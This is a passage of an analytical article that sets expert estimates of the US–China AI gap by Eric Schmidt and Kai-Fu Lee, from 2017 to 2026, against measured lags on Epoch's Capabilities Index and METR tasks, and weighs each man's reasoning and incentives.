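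A more modest case for a slowdown doesn't depend on distillation. Abu Baker argues that US companies could pause for about a month without risking their lead, and could agree to do so among themselves without a treaty with China. The ECI figures suggest the lead would survive such a pause, since even at its full pace China would gain little more than one point in a month. But the lead might not survive several pauses if AI is now speeding up AI research, because each pause would also delay the tools that US companies use to stay ahead.

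## What Kai-Fu Lee and Eric Schmidt said, and when

Epoch AI's index goes back only to 2023. The best-known estimates of the gap for earlier years come from people who knew the industry, including Eric Schmidt and Kai-Fu Lee. Schmidt was Google's chief executive while Lee ran the company's business in China. Over almost a decade, their estimates have ranged from China being in the lead to being four years behind.

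### Schmidt: from "an eternity" to "very close behind"

In November 2017 Schmidt predicted that the United States would keep its lead in AI for five years and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). He was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and was speaking at a summit organised by the think tank CNAS. His prediction was about advanced AI in general, since chatbots like ChatGPT did not yet exist.

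On 23 February 2021, Schmidt told the US Senate Armed Services Committee that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or ten". He was then chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which was about to publish its final report. Senator Joni Ernst had asked him how the Pentagon's AI strategy compared with China's. Before giving his estimate, Schmidt said it was "hard to know what China is doing internally" and pointed to a classified report. Both quotations are from the committee's transcript, *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2022).

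He was worried because he expected China to immediately adopt anything invented in open-source AI. He also mentioned China's investment, its technical education and the free flow of information between its companies and its military. These are reasons to expect the lead to shrink, but they do not explain why it was one or two years.

The estimate also covered a field in which each country led in some areas. In his written testimony, Schmidt called China a peer in some areas of research and said it was already more advanced in certain applications. At the hearing, according to the South China Morning Post, he said the Chinese were "well ahead in areas like face recognition".

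By May 2024, Schmidt's estimate of the US lead had grown to "two or three years probably", which he told Bloomberg was "an eternity" in his world, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* lists a chip shortage and US sanctions among the problems facing China's AI industry.

Later that year, in another Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, Schmidt said he had been wrong to conclude from a meeting that China was two to two and a half years behind. He said Chinese companies had released language models in the previous couple of weeks that rivalled the best American ones, and named Alibaba's Qwen and a model that the transcript spells "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan. He thought China had caught up or was "very close behind". Fox Business' *Former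 Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* also reports him saying that China had caught up over six months "in a way that is remarkable".

In March 2025 Schmidt and others published a strategy paper on superintelligent AI. According to Fortune (2025), they expect rival states to sabotage any country that tries to dominate AI alone, much as nuclear powers deter one another. This argument does not depend on how many months China is behind, because a country can sabotage a data centre without being able to build an equally good model.

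### Lee: from a Chinese lead to six to 12 months behind

Lee's early statements were about the use of AI. Barrett (2018), in *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race*, reported that Lee saw China ahead in implementing it. A few weeks later, Stanford HAI's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* (2019) summarised a talk in which Lee said China had taken the lead.

ChatGPT made that view look doubtful. The Wire China wrote that the future Lee predicted in *AI Superpowers* had not arrived. It also repeated a story, which its source called apocryphal, that a senior Chinese official phoned Lee to ask how the Americans had come up with ChatGPT.

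Lee said in May 2024 that China was still waiting for its "ChatGPT moment", which Americans had had 17 months earlier (Rai, 2024, *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’*). This was a lag in public adoption, and it was still growing. A country could have models as good as ChatGPT before any of them became widely used.

Kai-Fu Lee first gave separate estimates for stronger and weaker Chinese developers at a private equity forum in September 2024. He said the top companies' language models were six to nine months behind their US counterparts and less advanced ones were about 15 months behind, according to NBC DFW. But he expected Chinese apps to spread much faster than American ones.

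In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Lee revised the figure in a Reuters interview. Mo and Wu quote him saying that China had been six to nine months behind "in everything", but was now probably three months behind "in some of the core technologies". Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025) adds that he considered China ahead in areas such as infrastructure software engineering, the work of making large numbers of chips run efficiently together. The three-month figure therefore applied only to some technologies, although the headline gives it as the gap between the countries.

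In October 2025 Lee told the TED AI conference that the United States would stay ahead in research and in business use of AI, while China would come to dominate consumer apps and robotics, VentureBeat reported. The WSJ Leadership Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee* summarises a similar argument he made at a business summit in London in 2026.

In autumn 2026, Lee told Bloomberg that China was about six months behind, down from three to four years when ChatGPT appeared. According to *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026), an account of the interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), he said Chinese open models performed as well as the best models of six months earlier, at a third of the price. He compared OpenAI and Anthropic to Apple, and Chinese developers to Google, whose Android system is cheaper and more widely used.

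In November Lee gave a wider range, telling Fortune that Chinese open-weight models were six to 12 months behind those of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*). He also said that it was reasonable to doubt whether China could make a breakthrough, and that the United States was "way ahead on that".

### How an informed person arrives at years

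Neither man published a calculation, but their remarks show what they based their estimates on, most obviously chips. At the 2021 hearing, Schmidt said the United States needed to stay two semiconductor generations ahead of China, and he repeated this in a television interview reported by Borak. If a generation lasts about two years, that would be a lead of about four years in chips. Someone who assumes that a country's models can be only as good as its chips will estimate the lag in AI in years too.

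Lee reasoned similarly at first. He says in CEOInterviews' *Kai-Fu Lee* that he thought US export controls might work because training a model takes a lot of chips. He also says people underestimated how cleverly Chinese engineers would get around the shortage.

A simple calculation shows how a shortage of computing power turns into years. Suppose again that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given score to a sixth every year. A developer with only a share *s* of its rival's computing power then reaches each score later by

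lag in years = ln(1/s) / ln 6

In the Bloomberg interview, Lee estimated that DeepSeek had 1 to 3 per cent of the computing power of its US competitors. The formula gives a lag of about two years for 3 per cent and two and a half for 1 per cent. After his meeting, Schmidt believed the lag was that long, though there is no evidence that he calculated it this way. But Lee said that DeepSeek's results were almost as good as the Americans', and he put the lag at about six months. If his figures are even roughly right, total computing power is a poor guide to how far behind a country's best model is.

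An estimate in years can also come from how quickly new technology spreads. In a written statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Schmidt said the consensus was that mid-tier models were about eighteen months to two years behind frontier models. He was not writing about China in particular, but anyone who counted Chinese developers as mid-tier would have put China about two years behind without testing any Chinese models.

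Visits and meetings can give a sense of things public tests don't measure, such as how good a company's engineers are. But these impressions go out of date quickly, and hosts choose what to show. Schmidt, for example, said he was mistaken when he came away from a meeting believing the lag was more than two years. A few weeks of new releases convinced him there was almost none.

Some estimates in years may also refer to how long China would need to build an AI industry as strong as the American one. That would take much longer than matching one model, because it includes chip factories, research universities, investors and customers, all of which take years to build up. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says that China went from up to five years behind to a few months, but it may be comparing an estimate for the whole industry with one for individual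 models.

Until 2023 there were also few Chinese chatbots to test. People estimating the gap had to rely mostly on chips, talent and money, which all pointed to a long American lead.

### The estimates against measured lags

The table compares each estimate with the closest measurement for the same date. It includes one from Recorded Future, a US company that analyses security threats.

| Date | Estimate | Closest measurement |
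|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Schmidt: 1–2 years | None |
| November 2022 (said in 2026) | Lee: 3–4 years | None |
| May 2024 | Schmidt: 2–3 years | 14 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its maximum |
| September 2024 | Lee: 6–9 months for top companies, about 15 for others | About 4 months on the ECI (average from June 2024 to the end of 2025); 18 months for Qwen2.5-72B on METR's tasks |
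| Later in 2024 | Schmidt: caught up or very close | The same ECI average; 3.5 months for DeepSeek-V3 on METR's tasks |
| March 2025 | Lee: 3 months in some core technologies | 3–4 months on the ECI, counted from OpenAI's o1 |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future: 3–6 months | 6 months for DeepSeek-R1-0528 on METR's tasks |
| September 2026 | Lee: about 6 months | Just under 6 months on the ECI |
| November 2026 | Lee: 6–12 months | Almost 7 months on the ECI by release dates, about 10 from the score gap |

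Schmidt's May 2024 estimate is the furthest from the measurements. Taken literally, it means that the best Chinese model was only as good as US models were between May 2021 and May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Yet by Epoch AI's original calculation, a Chinese model passed GPT-4 that same month, when GPT-4 was 14 months old. Even the longest lag in Epoch AI's series was about half his figure.

He might have been thinking of unreleased US models. But for the gap to be two years rather than 14 months, US companies would have needed models at least ten months ahead of anything they had released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview to themselves for only six weeks.

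The estimate was also wrong as a forecast. A lag of two or three years meant that China would match the US models of May 2024 between May 2026 and May 2027. But DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after Schmidt's interview and which was the best US model that summer.

When Schmidt changed his mind, he was right that the gap had narrowed. The ECI lag dropped sharply after May 2024, but it then averaged about four months until the end of 2025, so China had not quite caught up.

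His 2017 forecast has proved more accurate. He predicted that the United States would lead for five years. That period ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the lead lasted at least that long. Whether China then caught up "extremely quickly" depends on what he meant. Chinese models passed GPT-4 in 2024, but they had still not overtaken US models on the ECI four years after ChatGPT.

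### Can anyone check Lee's three to four years?

Lee's figure for the time of ChatGPT's launch is harder to test. Three to four years before November 2022 was late 2018 to late 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2. A test would have to compare the best Chinese model of 2022 with American models of GPT-2's generation. Most benchmarks in today's indices would be useless for this, because models that weak would score close to zero or no better than chance. Epoch AI's series doesn't cover the launch, because it starts in January 2023.

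If Lee's later estimate is right, Chinese language models in late 2022 were about as good as American ones had been in 2019, when he told a Stanford audience that China had taken the lead. The two statements can both be true only if they are about different things. In 2019 he could point to how widely Chinese companies used AI, while his figure for 2022 is based on a comparison with ChatGPT.

If Lee meant that China would need three years to catch up, he was too pessimistic. A Chinese model passed GPT-4, which is better than the original ChatGPT, within 18 months of ChatGPT's launch.

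Lee's other estimates are mostly close to the measurements. In September 2024, his estimate of six to nine months was longer than the average ECI lag but much shorter than METR's 18 months for Qwen2.5-72B, which was then new. He may have been considering both answering questions and working through long tasks, or he may just have been lucky. In September 2026, his estimate of six months matched the ECI lag almost exactly.

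The range Lee gave in November 2026 covers the results of two ways of measuring the lag. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's reported ECI score of 162 is right, the first US model to beat it was almost seven months old by then. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days before Fortune published its article, was 12 points ahead of Kimi, or about ten months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. Lee did not say how he got his range, so the match may be a coincidence.

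### Why estimates move after big releases

Both men changed their figures after particular models came out. Schmidt cited Qwen and a model that was probably Hunyuan, and Lee cited DeepSeek. These revisions were sensible, because a strong model is much better evidence about the gap than a chip shortage.

But the timing of these estimates can make the gap look smaller than it usually is. Journalists are most likely to ask experts about China just after a strong Chinese release, when the lag is near its shortest. An expert who judges by the newest model will then estimate a shorter lag than the year's average, even if he is right about that model.

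New US models can also increase estimates of the gap. US companies released several stronger models between Lee's two estimates in autumn 2026, and the upper end of his range rose from six months to 12. He may have reacted to those releases, or he may have been more cautious in the second interview.

### What each man stands to gain

Lee has money and his reputation invested in Chinese AI. He founded the Beijing start-up 01.AI, which reached a $1 billion valuation in its first year, as Osawa and Yang reported. In an interview transcribed by CEOInterviews, he says he started it because he "couldn't just stand on the sidelines investing". His venture capital firm, Sinovation Ventures, has backed more than 300 companies, and Time Sensitive's *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity* says it invests in Chinese start-ups, many of them in AI. 01.AI also installs models on customers'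 premises, because chief executives do not want their data to leave the company. That service is easier to sell if customers believe downloadable models are nearly as good as closed ones.

Schmidt has comparable interests on the American side. He invests in US AI companies, including Anthropic, and he spent years urging the government to spend more on AI and chips. He gains as an investor if people think the US lead is large, but a small lead better supported his advice that Congress should act. Ernst took his estimate of "one or two years" as a warning and replied that five to ten would be a much more comfortable margin.

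It is hard to predict from Lee's and Schmidt's interests which way either man would exaggerate, and some of what they said went against those interests. Lee told investors that the best Chinese models were at least half a year behind, and later said that the United States was far ahead in breakthroughs. Schmidt, who had money in American companies, publicly admitted that he had overestimated their lead. Neither man explained how he arrived at his estimates, so nobody can recalculate them with different assumptions.

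### What judgement adds to test scores

Recorded Future's estimate of three to six months was a considered assessment by analysts, not a remark in an interview. It fits the evidence from spring 2025 well and is close to the figure Lee gave two months earlier. It also shows that estimates based on judgement can be in months rather than years once there are good Chinese models to examine.

Other experts gave similar estimates the following winter. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models were six months behind, according to PolitiFact. The ECI lag averaged six months from January to August that year. PolitiFact also reports an estimate that a Chinese company will match the best new US model within roughly six to 18 months. This estimate predicts how long catching up will take, and its upper end allows for exceptional models such as GPT-4.

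Experts can also consider things that benchmarks don't measure. Hassabis knows what his company has not yet released. Lee distinguishes between inventing a method and making a cheaper version of it. Benchmark scores don't show this difference, because a model that copies an idea can score as well as the one that introduced it. If Lee is right that the United States is far ahead in breakthroughs, Chinese developers could stay six months behind for years and still find it hard to take the lead.

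An expert can also judge how easily the gap might change, which no index measures. In September 2026, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*), and the swings between releases suggest that she has a point.

Such judgements are most useful when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Lee's September 2024 estimate gave separate figures for strong and weak developers, so later tests could contradict either one. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds" behind. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, and a tiny gap would support its argument that export controls were not working. Huang's remark is false by every measurement of the time if taken literally, and it can't be tested if he meant it figuratively.
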